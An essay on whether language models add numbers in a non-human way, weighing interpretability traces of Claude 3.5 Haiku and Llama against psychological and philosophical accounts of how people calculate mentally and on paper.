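# Comparing language models with textbook algorithms or with how people actually calculate and read

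## The claim and the school methods behind it

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large body of text. Its makers do not write the rules of arithmetic into it, yet it can add. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, have begun to find out how, and the methods they find often differ from those children learn at school. Some readers conclude that the models compute in a way foreign to people. That conclusion depends on a view of how people compute, which psychologists have long studied through experiments. The same issue comes up with reading, because children learn at school to sound out words letter by letter, but practised readers may not read that way.

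The sum 36 + 59 has become the usual example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, adds the two numbers. They found two parallel calculations. One estimates the rough size of the answer, near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which the model outputs. In this account, the model never carries a one. Journalists who covered the finding called the method odd, weird and bizarre.

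A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. To produce one token, it runs its input once through a stack of layers in a *forward pass*. A longer answer takes many forward passes, each of which starts from all the text so far, including what the model has just written. This lets the model use a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps that it writes out before its answer, as a pupil shows working. Within a single pass, researchers look for *features* and *circuits*. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something identifiable, such as "the sum ends in 5", though Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion is still fuzzy. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation.

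The finding about 36+59 concerns a forward pass, with no working written before the answer. If asked to show its steps first, the model could have written out the school method line by line, so even a single model can add in more than one way.

### The argument in steps

The journalists did not attach a worked-out argument to their adjectives, but it is easy enough to supply one.

1. People add by method S, the school method.
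2. The model does not add by method S.
3. So the model computes in a non-human way.

The second premise has fair but qualified support. Lindsey and colleagues report that their technique gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they offer their cases as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts but don't guarantee that it operates in others. Other teams have also found methods that schools don't teach, in other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points along a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, describe a method closer to the school one, in which models predict carries using a rule of thumb that looks only one digit ahead. It works fairly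 well for adding two numbers but fails for more. "Does not use S" therefore covers several methods, some of them much further from S than others.

The disputed premise is the first, which can mean two things. It may mean that people *can* add by S, which is true of almost anyone who went to school, given a pencil. The conclusion does not follow from this, because a person who can use S may use something else most of the time. The premise may also mean that people *do* add by S when they see 36+59 and answer without writing anything down. The argument requires a slightly stronger version of this second meaning, that S is more or less the only method people use. If people use S on some occasions and three other methods on others, then a model that never uses S only lacks one of four human methods. Experiments are needed to find out how often people use each method, because someone who learned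 S as a child may not use it to add mentally.

Rejecting the first premise would not show that models add as people do. Models and people could both use methods other than S and still differ from each other. The helix, for example, might have no counterpart in how people think. The conclusion could therefore be true even if this argument for it is bad.

The 2023 forum post *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* argues for the conclusion without mentioning school. It starts from the principle that a system can predict a process well without resembling it. For example, a programmer can correctly work out in their head what a short program will print, but they don't translate each line into machine code and execute the instructions one at a time, as the computer does. The post argues that the same could hold for a model that predicts text written by people. It adds that even human-looking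 mistakes give little reason to think otherwise, since there are many ways to get something wrong.

The author is right that human-like answers do not prove human-like processes. But this does not establish that the processes differ, as the author acknowledges by writing "probably". Establishing that requires examining the processes inside both the model and the person. The author also granted in the comments that the comparison was "slightly unfair", because it set one forward pass against a person with time to think and do research.

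### Adding 36 and 59 on paper

Since so much hangs on method S, it helps to see it done. Write the two numbers one under the other, so that ones stand under ones and tens under tens:

```
    1
    3 6
  + 5 9
  -----
    9 5
```

The pupil starts with the right-hand column. Six and nine make fifteen, which is too large for one column, so the pupil writes the 5 underneath and a small 1 at the top of the next column to the left. That 1 is the carry, and it stands for ten. In the tens column, one, three and five make nine, so the pupil writes 9 underneath, and the answer is 95.

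The procedure starts on the right because carries move left, so each column must wait for the one to its right. It handles one column at a time without using the overall size of the numbers, so someone following it cannot tell whether the answer is nearer 50 or 100 until the last column is done. It works for numbers of any length, using one rule for carrying and the hundred sums of two digits from 0 to 9. It also relies heavily on paper, which holds the finished 5 and the carried 1 while the pupil works on the next column. Without paper, the pupil must remember both digits and then reverse the order of the answer, because the method produces the ones digit first and English speakers say "ninety" before "five".

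The school method requires the pupil to add six and nine but does not specify how, so the pupil either remembers the answer or counts up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar step in their trace of Claude, a "lookup table" feature that responds to a number ending in 6 paired with a number ending in 9 and promotes an answer ending in 5. To choose between 8 and 9 for the tens digit, the pupil uses the carry, while the model uses its rough estimate of 92, which is close enough to 95 but too far from 85.

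So Claude's method is much closer to S than the word "bizarre" suggests. Both use memorised facts about single digits, and both need some way to get the tens right. Instead of carrying, Claude uses a rough estimate of the total. The first premise depends on whether people also make and use such an estimate.

### The school method as the human side

The researchers themselves, Lindsey and colleagues, word the comparison most carefully. They write that the model has memorised the table of one-digit sums "like many people do", which compares it with what people remember. In the next sentence they compare the rest of its strategy with an algorithm, calling it "a bit different than standard algorithms for addition used by humans". This can be read as referring only to the algorithms people use on paper, but a hurried reader will probably take it as a statement about how humans add.

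*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for a general audience, lists two ways the model might have been adding numbers. It might have memorised enormous tables of sums, or it might follow "the traditional longhand addition algorithms that we learn in school". The summary reports that the model did neither. But the list leaves out a third possibility, that the model adds in something like the way a person does without paper, even though the heading for this part is "Mental math". This omission makes the finding look stranger than it may be.

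The summary also reports that when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. If that is right, Claude's explanation is evidence that people describe S when they write about addition. That may be one reason why S comes to mind so readily as the human method.

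Press coverage dropped the qualifications. MIT Technology Review's editors put "bizarre inner workings" in the headline of their article, which a forum user called otter (2025) posted for discussion in *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings* on 27 March, the day Anthropic published. The article describes the model going through "a series of odd steps". PC Gamer's *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work* quotes that passage and calls the process "a very, very odd method to do the maths". It also takes the finding to explain why chatbots are bad at simple sums, which is puzzling, because the method it describes is unfamiliar but gets this sum right.

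TechSpot made the comparison most openly. Its writer reported "truly odd, sometimes inhuman ways of arriving at an answer" and said that where "the standard method" would add the ones and carry the ten, Claude "does something way weirder". This is nearly the full three-step argument, with the standard method standing in for the human one. The same article describes how Claude answers "What's the opposite of small?" in English, French and Chinese, using concepts that belong to no one language. Here the writer had no school procedure for comparison, and said Claude works "almost like a human would".

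Some readers drew a general conclusion about minds. In a forum discussion of the PC Gamer article *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work*, one commenter wrote that language models do not "think" as we understand thought. The commenter's clearest proof was the arithmetic, where the model is "not actually applying a structured, logical method the way humans can be taught to". The phrase "can be taught to" is more exact than anything in the press reports, but it describes what humans can learn to do. It supports a contrast with how humans think only if they still think that way after the lesson. Another commenter found it unsurprising that the model was not "doing actual maths", which defines arithmetic as the school method and excludes any other method, human or otherwise.

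By June 2026, some people were comparing language models' arithmetic with mental arithmetic instead of pencil-and-paper methods. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, old_sound started a thread about *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, an essay on how language models do sums. One commenter called arithmetic within a forward pass "an LLM version of quick mental math", and another likened it to the drilled tables that people fall back on before they reach for pen and paper. A third brought up Rube Goldberg, the cartoonist of absurdly complicated machines.

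These are examples, and nobody seems to have counted how often writers on language models use the school method to represent human calculation. The researchers also hedge their wording, which is a reason not to attribute the view to the whole field.

Other readers objected almost at once that they used the supposedly odd method themselves. In the forum discussion of the PC Gamer article, one person quoted the "odd steps" passage and replied that this was how they did sums, adding that they felt "a little targeted". Another explained that they would multiply 72 by 13 by adding ten times 72 (720) to three times 72 (216) to get 936. Long multiplication on paper uses the same two products, usually in the other order, and every step is exact, so this reader's method is closer to the school's than to Claude's way of adding, which relies on a rough estimate. A further commenter questioned the first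 reader's method, since anyone who bothers to estimate the answer might as well calculate it properly. Another said they were decent with pen and paper but, in their head, were never sure they had "remembered to carry the 1", so they apparently do use the school method mentally and go wrong at the carry.

Of the three people here who described how they calculate, only the first claimed to do what Claude does. This is weak anecdotal evidence, because the people who replied chose to do so, and the first had just read a description of the method they then recognised as theirs. Claude's account of its own arithmetic did not match the trace, and people's accounts of theirs may not always be accurate either. Experimenters can avoid relying on these accounts by measuring response times and errors, since different methods should take longer on different sums and go wrong in different places.

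## Which human baseline is fair

Response times and errors can show whether a model adds as people do only once we define what that requires. A person and a model can both answer 95 despite the physical differences between a brain and a rack of computer chips. The dispute is about how similar their methods of calculation must be.

### What counts as the same computation

The vision scientist David Marr proposed in the early 1980s that one can describe any system that processes information at three levels. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and by which steps it gets from one to the other. The *implementational* level covers the material that carries out the steps. Here are four systems that all get 95 from 36 + 59:

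| System | Steps | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil using the school method | Adds the ones, writes 5, carries 1, adds the tens | Brain, hand, pencil and paper |
| Mechanical adding machine | Turns the ones wheel nine places on from 6 to 5, which pushes the tens wheel on by one | Gears |
| Person who rounds | Adds 60 to 36 to get 96, then takes away 1 | Brain |
| Computer working in binary | Adds 100100 and 111011 column by column from the right to get 1011111 | Transistors |

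All four match at the computational level. The pupil and the brass adding machine also take roughly the same steps, despite their different physical makeup. The pupil and the person who rounds have the same kind of brain but take different steps. Whether the binary computer uses the pupil's method depends on how finely one describes the method. Both work from the right and carry, but in this sum the pupil carries in the first column, while the computer's only carry comes in the last, where two 32s make 64.

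The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a program explains how a person thinks only if it reaches its answers by the same steps as the person, built from the same basic operations. He called this *strong equivalence*, and called merely giving the same answers *weak equivalence*. One of his tests was whether problems that take the person longer also take the program more work, as they should if both follow the same steps. This test is hard to apply to a language model's forward pass, which runs through the same number of layers for 2 + 2 as for 36 + 59. Researchers have to compare errors or look inside the model instead.

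The claim that language models compute in a non-human way is only interesting at the algorithmic level. If giving the same answers were enough to count as computing like a person, every working calculator would add like a person. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that if the physical material mattered, no silicon machine could share a human ability, whatever experiments found, so they set the material aside and compare algorithms.

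Evidence about a model's steps is harder to get than evidence about its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between what a model does, what information researchers can decode from its activity, and whether the model uses that information. Suppose someone trains a small program to read "the sum ends in 5" off a model's activity. The program may have learned to calculate the last digit itself, or the information may be present in the model without affecting its answer. To rule out both possibilities, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes too.

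Researchers can also look for the wrong thing inside a model. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from its activity in a simple way only when they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Similarly, someone who searches a model only for the carried ones of textbook addition may miss how it adds.

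### An inflated picture of people

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), the philosopher Cameron Buckner named one way of choosing a bad baseline *anthropofabulation*. It combines defining an ability by the human version with exaggerating how well people usually perform. His example was the debate over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Sceptics took the standard to be an abstract, all-purpose ability to represent what others think, and chimpanzees didn't meet it. Yet a leading sceptic conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings either.

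His corrective comes from David Hume, who wrote that when we explain a mental operation common to people and animals, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". Researchers should therefore raise the same doubts about the person that they raise about the chimpanzee.

In a later paper, *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) responds to the complaint that artificial neural networks need far more examples than people do. He argues that critics undercount the human examples. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so an infant's ten minutes with a new toy, which may look like one example, provides at least 6,000 views. The brain also replays its memories during sleep. Buckner thinks a fair count might run to tens of thousands.

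Buckner attributes the inflated view of human abilities to introspection and cultural tradition. School is one such tradition, and he cites evidence that typical maths students rely on perception and pattern-matching more than one would guess without evidence.

The school method only partly fits his diagnosis of an inflated human baseline. The commenter who denied that a language model was "doing actual maths" did define arithmetic by a human procedure, but carrying digits is hardly a greater achievement than rounding 59 to 60. The exaggeration is in assuming that people's mental arithmetic is as exact and general as the written procedure, so "idealised" may be a better word than "inflated".

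Buckner grants that reasoning from a bad baseline sometimes reaches the right answer by chance, and in the later paper he says he isn't trying to establish a deep similarity between people and networks. He also leaves out language, including large models such as GPT-3, because it needs its own treatment. His argument gives a reason to measure how people add, but it doesn't predict that the measurements will look like Claude's two parallel calculations.

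A critic of the models can reply that the best human performance is the right standard because it sets people apart. Buckner objects only to treating exceptional performance as the one genuine form of an ability, not to studying it. If the critic wants to test people at their best, with paper and time to check, Hume's rule requires testing the model at its best too, with room to write out its working.

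### Competence and mechanism

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does with that knowledge under particular constraints. English speakers know the grammar of a sentence with several nested clauses, but they get lost in it because they run out of memory. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they do so because they have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which shows that they do know something about gravity.

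Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Experimenters can put human-like constraints on the machine, put machine-like constraints on people, or adapt the task to each. A fair test may still confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some signs but never the grammar.

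This distinction can be used to defend the school method as the human baseline, but the defense works better for some calculations than for others. It treats the school method as people's competence, and their mental shortcuts as what remains of it when memory runs short. That is plausible for a person who knows the rule and forgets to carry the 1, but much less plausible for a person who adds 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1. More memory might lead that person back to carrying, but the calculation they did was a different method, not a failed attempt to carry.

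Millière and Rathkopf apply the same distinction to language models and describe two biases. *Auxiliary oversight* means taking a failure as proof that an ability is missing when something else may have caused it. Their examples include small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Such a network can contain a circuit that solves the problem in general and still get new sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier interfere. We therefore can't tell from a wrong answer which methods a network has.

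The other bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people, however well it does. Millière and Rathkopf again use addition as their example. They argue that if a model has learned a general algorithm for adding, we shouldn't deny that it can add just because people use a somewhat different one. Their criterion is whether the model's method extends to new cases. A model that had only memorised a table of sums would fail, since it couldn't work out a sum outside the table.

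None of this means that models add as people do. Firestone is concerned with how similar the processing is, but he argues only that different behaviour need not reflect different capacities, and he leaves it to fair tests to find out which differences are deep. Millière and Rathkopf suppose that the mechanisms differ and still defend the model's competence. A reader who agrees with all three can still think that Claude adds in a non-human way, but can't infer from this that Claude can't really add.

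Their defence also requires a method to be general. It isn't chauvinism to criticise the one-digit lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues described for failing when adding more than two numbers, because the same criticism would apply to a person who added that way.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities can guide the start of a search but shouldn't serve as requirements. They are answering the objection that there is no other yardstick, since people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. By their standard, it is sensible to look first for the school method inside a model that adds.

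### What the paper does

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched the crew aboard a navy ship work out its position with charts, instruments and one another's help. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he argued that when someone carries out an algorithm by writing symbols down, the algorithm describes the person and the paper together, and the person does only part of it. In the written version of 36 + 59, the pupil recognises digits, recalls single-digit sums, moves their eyes and writes, while the page holds the intermediate results. Attributing the whole procedure to the pupil's head therefore overstates what the pupil does mentally.

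Some philosophers go further and count a notebook that someone regularly consults as part of that person's mind, a view known as *extended cognition*. Hutchins's point about arithmetic requires only that the boundary between thinker and tools be the same for people and models. Van Duijn and colleagues draw a similar boundary between a bare model and one with added software that stores notes and retrieves them when relevant.

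The best reply is that people can internalise a written procedure. A child who has done hundreds of column sums may come to picture the columns, and the forum commenter who was never sure of having "remembered to carry the 1" seems to carry without paper. Hutchins's argument allows for this, but it also implies that skill on paper is no evidence of what happens in the head. Anyone who thinks that people carry mentally therefore needs evidence from mental calculation.

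### Matching the conditions

These arguments support comparing one forward pass with fast, unaided calculation, and a chain of thought with written work. Most of the reasoning comes from Millière and Rathkopf. They liken a model that must answer directly to a student who fails a problem in their head but solves it at once with pen and paper. They also cite theoretical work showing that models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but that each further token a model writes can extend what it can compute.

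Under this rule, the fair baseline for the trace of Claude adding 36 and 59 is an adult who answers without writing anything down. The school method is the baseline for the column sum that Claude can write out when asked.

Mismatched test conditions can reverse a result. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses. Lampinen later noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no preparation. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had been given.

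The matching rule is still rough, partly because it is hard to compare serial depth, the number of steps that can follow one another. The mid-sized models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied have about thirty layers that run in sequence. A neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to another, so a second of thought leaves room for perhaps one or two hundred successive steps. These figures differ by less than a factor of ten, but nobody knows how much of a brain's work one layer is equivalent to.

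It probably matters more that a person can keep calculating. Someone who doesn't have the answer after a second can take another two to silently add 30 and 50, add 6 and 9, and combine the results. A forward pass ends at the last layer whether or not the calculation has finished. "Mental arithmetic" covers both immediate answers and answers that people work out over several seconds, and a forward pass is a fair match only for the immediate ones.

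An experimental model by Geiping and colleagues, which Millière and Rathkopf describe, comes closer to silent working because it can pass its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. In one example, the model has to fill the blank in a sentence about putting glow sticks in mason jars, where the writer needed larger jars because the blank "were too big". After a few rounds the model favours "jars", and after more rounds it favours "glow sticks", without writing anything in between. A standard language model can't do this and must write if it needs more steps.

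People and models also differ in memory, since people can hold only a few items in mind and soon lose them, while a model has the exact digits of the prompt available throughout the pass. An experimenter can reduce this difference by leaving the sum on the screen, or increase it by reading the sum aloud. Answer length matters too. Two digits may fit in one token, but a long answer takes several, so the model runs several passes even when it shows no working.

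A chain of thought stores intermediate results as paper does, but it is running text, so a model can't go back and write a small 1 above an earlier column. It also serves some of the same purposes as talking to oneself.

I would not expect any rule to remove all these differences, and the matching rule is most useful for what it excludes.

It is not fair to compare a model's forward pass with a person using a pencil, as TechSpot did. Experimenters can make the comparison closer by following Firestone and putting machine-like constraints on people: a strict time limit, the digits in view, and a single answer with no working.

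### Equally strange underneath

Scott Alexander defends language models differently in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which answers people who dismiss them as mere next-token predictors. He argues that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, and that brains then learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. Yet someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction or prediction. Similarly, knowing that a model was trained to predict tokens does not tell us how it calculates internally.

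Alexander claims that the low-level algorithms beneath ordinary thinking are "approximately equally creepy in humans and AIs". He cites Anthropic research showing that Claude judges when a line of text is about to end by rotating helices in a six-dimensional space. His human example is brain cells that help track location, which one team describes in terms of doughnut-shaped codes.

His separation of levels is useful for arithmetic. Claude's internal features are part of its mechanism, so it would be fairer to compare them with whatever neurons do during a sum than with what adding feels like. It would also be fairer to compare Claude's written working with a person's written working.

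The evidence that the two are "equally" strange is thin, though. Alexander says only that human thoughts "probably" involve something at least as weird, and the research he cites is about location, not arithmetic. Even if he is right, two processes can be equally strange without being similar, just as Basque and Korean may seem equally foreign to an English speaker without being alike.

Alexander also assumes that human arithmetic feels like the school method, even though he wants to narrow the gap. His examples of normal mathematical steps are reciting a mnemonic for the order of operations and "carrying the one". He attributes this kind of thinking to AIs as well, which doesn't fit the trace of 36 + 59.

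### How closely must two methods match?

Any two systems look alike if the description is loose enough. "Combines remembered facts about digits with something that works out the tens" fits Claude, the pupil with paper and many people who add in their heads. A looser description, "turns two numbers into their sum", also fits a pocket calculator. This is a serious objection to the claim that models add like people, but the claim that they add differently has a similar problem, because with a fine enough description no two people add alike, and perhaps no one adds the same way twice. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers must choose the level of description on principle, but there is no formula for choosing it.

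A description should predict something that could turn out false. "Works from the right and carries" fits both the pupil and the binary computer, while "carries when a column reaches ten" fits only the pupil. The narrower description can be tested because decimal and binary addition need carries on different sums. The sum 36 + 27 needs a carry in decimal but none in binary, while 33 + 41 needs two carries in binary and none in decimal. If people are slower or less accurate on 36 + 27 than on 33 + 41, that counts in favour of the narrower description. Researchers should also settle on the description before they see the results, or they can adjust it until the two sides match.

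We can use the differences between people to judge how far a model's method is from a human one. If two adults count as using the same method despite small differences in their steps, a model that differs from them by no more than that should count as using it too. Calling a model's method non-human would be informative if its steps fell well outside the range found among people.

Another objection is that the task may force the resemblance. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so any system that adds correctly in base ten has to follow this rule. The mileage counter in an old car follows it with a wheel, which is no reason to think the car has a mind like ours. If people and models both worked out the last digit separately, that would be weak evidence that their minds are alike, but it would still count against calling the method non-human.

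Evidence that a model works the way people do is stronger when the two share features that the task does not require. Exact addition doesn't require mistakes on any particular sums. It doesn't require a rough estimate near 92 either, since the school method works without one. But models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human habits without the processes that cause them in people. Models also need far more language than children do before they begin to pass theory-of-mind tests, which suggests to Van Duijn and colleagues that similar scores don't show similar computations.

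The hardest objection to answer concerns people's control over how they calculate. An adult who gets 95 by estimating can decide to check the answer by carrying. They can also use carrying on twelve-digit numbers, or adapt it to base nine, where a column carries when it reaches nine and 36 + 58 makes 105. Van Duijn and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models did much worse on arithmetic in base nine than in base ten. They add that models trained to reason at length have done much better on a related test, decoding simple ciphers, though their accuracy still depends partly on how probable the answer is as text.

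Most people would probably struggle with base nine in their heads, so a fair test would let both sides write or neither. A model that can write can carry, check the result and start again. Even when neither side can write, a person can silently inspect an answer and try another method in a few seconds, which a model cannot do in a single forward pass. The human baseline should therefore include the school method as one of several procedures that people can choose. The weight it deserves depends on how often adults choose it when they have no paper.

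## Tracing how language models add

A fair comparison with adults doing mental arithmetic needs a step-by-step account of both the model and the adults. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic published it on the same day as the paper by Lindsey and colleagues.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, whose layers contain two main kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each position with thousands of simple units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a *replacement model*. The version for Haiku has 30 million units called features,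 of which about 235 are active on an average token. The researchers then traced which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model produced an answer.

### From 36 and 59 to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". The features that matter are active at the equals sign, the last token before the answer, and they form two main paths:

| Path | Features for the numbers | Lookup feature | Feature for the sum |
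|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | One number is near 57 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Exact | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The labels in the rough path don't sum correctly (36 and 60 make 96) because each is only the researchers' name for the middle of a fuzzy range. Ameisen and colleagues also found a third path, with precision between that of these two, which the shorter accounts omit. The paths converge on a feature for sums that end in 95, and the model outputs 95.

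Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so a rough total and a last digit are enough to find a sum if the rough total is off by less than 5. The sum is then the nearest number with the right last digit. Haiku's estimate of 92 is close enough to give the correct sum, 95. An estimate of 90 would be equally close to 85 and 95, and 89 would give 85.

The rough path must be precise enough to distinguish 95 from 85 and 105. Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is as far from 95 as from 105. Adding only the tens doesn't work either, because a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98. That range includes both 85 and 95, which differ by the carried ten. The rough path therefore needs some information about the ones digits, if only that 36 is past the middle of the thirties and 59 is almost 60.

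Lindsey and colleagues compared the lookup features to the addition table that people memorise, but Ameisen and colleagues give a more mundane reason for them. A feature adds up the contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature took its input directly from the two numbers and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the totals for the second pair of sums add up to the same amount as the totals for the first pair. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must pass it too, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A model with this design therefore can't get from two numbers to "the sum is 5" in one step. It needs intermediate features for particular combinations, whether or not it was trained on addition tables.

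### Checking what the features do

To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They plotted the feature's activity on a square grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature that depends on only one of the numbers makes stripes parallel to a side. A feature for the size of the sum makes a diagonal band, because sums with the same total, such as 40 + 52, 41 + 51 and 42 + 50, lie on one diagonal line. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 makes a lattice of separate dots. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, in either order, so an ideal version would be active on 200 of the sums, while a feature for every sum ending in 5 would be active on 1,000.

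For sums of this size, the plots describe a feature completely, which is rarely possible with ordinary language. They also exposed mistakes. The researchers had looked only at examples of text and thought that a feature for 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether Haiku's answer depends on these features, which a plot can't show, by reversing groups of them, setting each feature to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for either number's last digit disrupted the exact path and left the rough path mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size did the opposite. With "ends in 6" reversed, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the rough total and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers advise taking such number patterns "with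 a grain of salt". Their results are better evidence that the two paths are separate than that the digits combine in any particular way.

### The same feature in a citation

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for the 6-and-9 feature in text that contains no sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had started at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so minute 45 was a likely end time. It was also active in a table of monthly costs, where each entry was the previous one plus a regular increase.

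The most surprising case was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year. The journal dates from 1960 and has one volume number per year, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The citation has no plus sign and doesn't mention 1959. Features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0 were also active. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

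The model can also use such features for intermediate results. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continued with 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but they also fed later features that used the 9 in the multiplication. Features that detect the type of expression favoured using the 9 as an intermediate result.

This reuse makes it unlikely that Haiku has simply stored the answers to particular sums. But a large part of the process is still unexplained. Before the addition features can act, the model has to determine that a citation calls for addition and which numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave the question of how it does this to future work.

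### How much the traces leave out

The traces describe the replacement model, which is only an approximation of the original. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement model by itself, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts. The original in that test was a small experimental model with 18 layers, not Haiku. The test was also fairly hard, because it included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. For Haiku, the researchers report a reconstruction error of 21.7%, which means that the features fail to capture roughly a fifth of what the MLPs do.

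When they trace a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as unexplained error so that the output matches the model's exactly, though the steps that produce it may still differ. The method also takes the attention heads' behaviour as given, so it can't explain why the model moves a piece of information from one token to another. The researchers name the features and sort them into groups by hand.

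The best protection against all this is to intervene in Haiku, as in the experiments with the reversed digits and the journal year. Even those experiments usually changed whole groups of features at once, in layers chosen because the change had the most effect there. They are enough to establish that a rough path and an exact path exist, but not that nothing else contributes to the answer.

### A bag of heuristics

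Other researchers had found a similar mixture before Anthropic by studying neurons directly in models that anyone can download. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, using short problems in all four basic operations, such as 226 − 68. To find the parts involved, the researchers used *activation patching*, which means running a model on one problem, replacing one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measuring how far the answer shifts.

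In Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion adjustable numbers, the identified components preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by how highly the correct answer scored. In the later layers, where the answer emerges, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough. The researchers sorted 91% of these neurons into simple types. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number.

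Each active neuron slightly raises the scores of certain answers, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. For 226 − 68, the correct answer 158 fits the patterns of many active neurons, while a wrong answer such as 168 fits only some of them. No single neuron has to determine the answer, and the model doesn't follow a fixed order of steps. Nikankin and colleagues therefore call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb.

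They tested the idea by silencing all the neurons of one type at a time. On problems that fitted the type's pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. A partial fall would be expected if the remaining types still push the model towards the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when they silenced neurons of every type relevant to a given problem. In Pythia, silencing 25 of these neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

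The model's mistakes also fit this picture. Problems it got wrong matched more neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less. The researchers had first thought that the model might fail on problems that matched too few neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia that its developers had saved during training, to check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They found no sign of one. Heuristic neurons already accounted for most of the accuracy in the earliest copy that was reasonably good at arithmetic.

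As Ameisen and colleagues say, Haiku's features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" are of the same kind as these neurons. But they could also see how the features connect, with lookup features feeding into features for the sum, and they suggest calling the result a "graph of heuristics". Unlike a bag of heuristics, a graph has intermediate steps that we can compare with the steps a person takes.

### One group of neurons per digit

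The "bag of heuristics" may be more organized than its name suggests. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons that each handle one decimal place. They studied three-digit addition and subtraction, mainly in models that read and write a number such as 347 as a single token. The input doesn't force these models to treat the digits separately.

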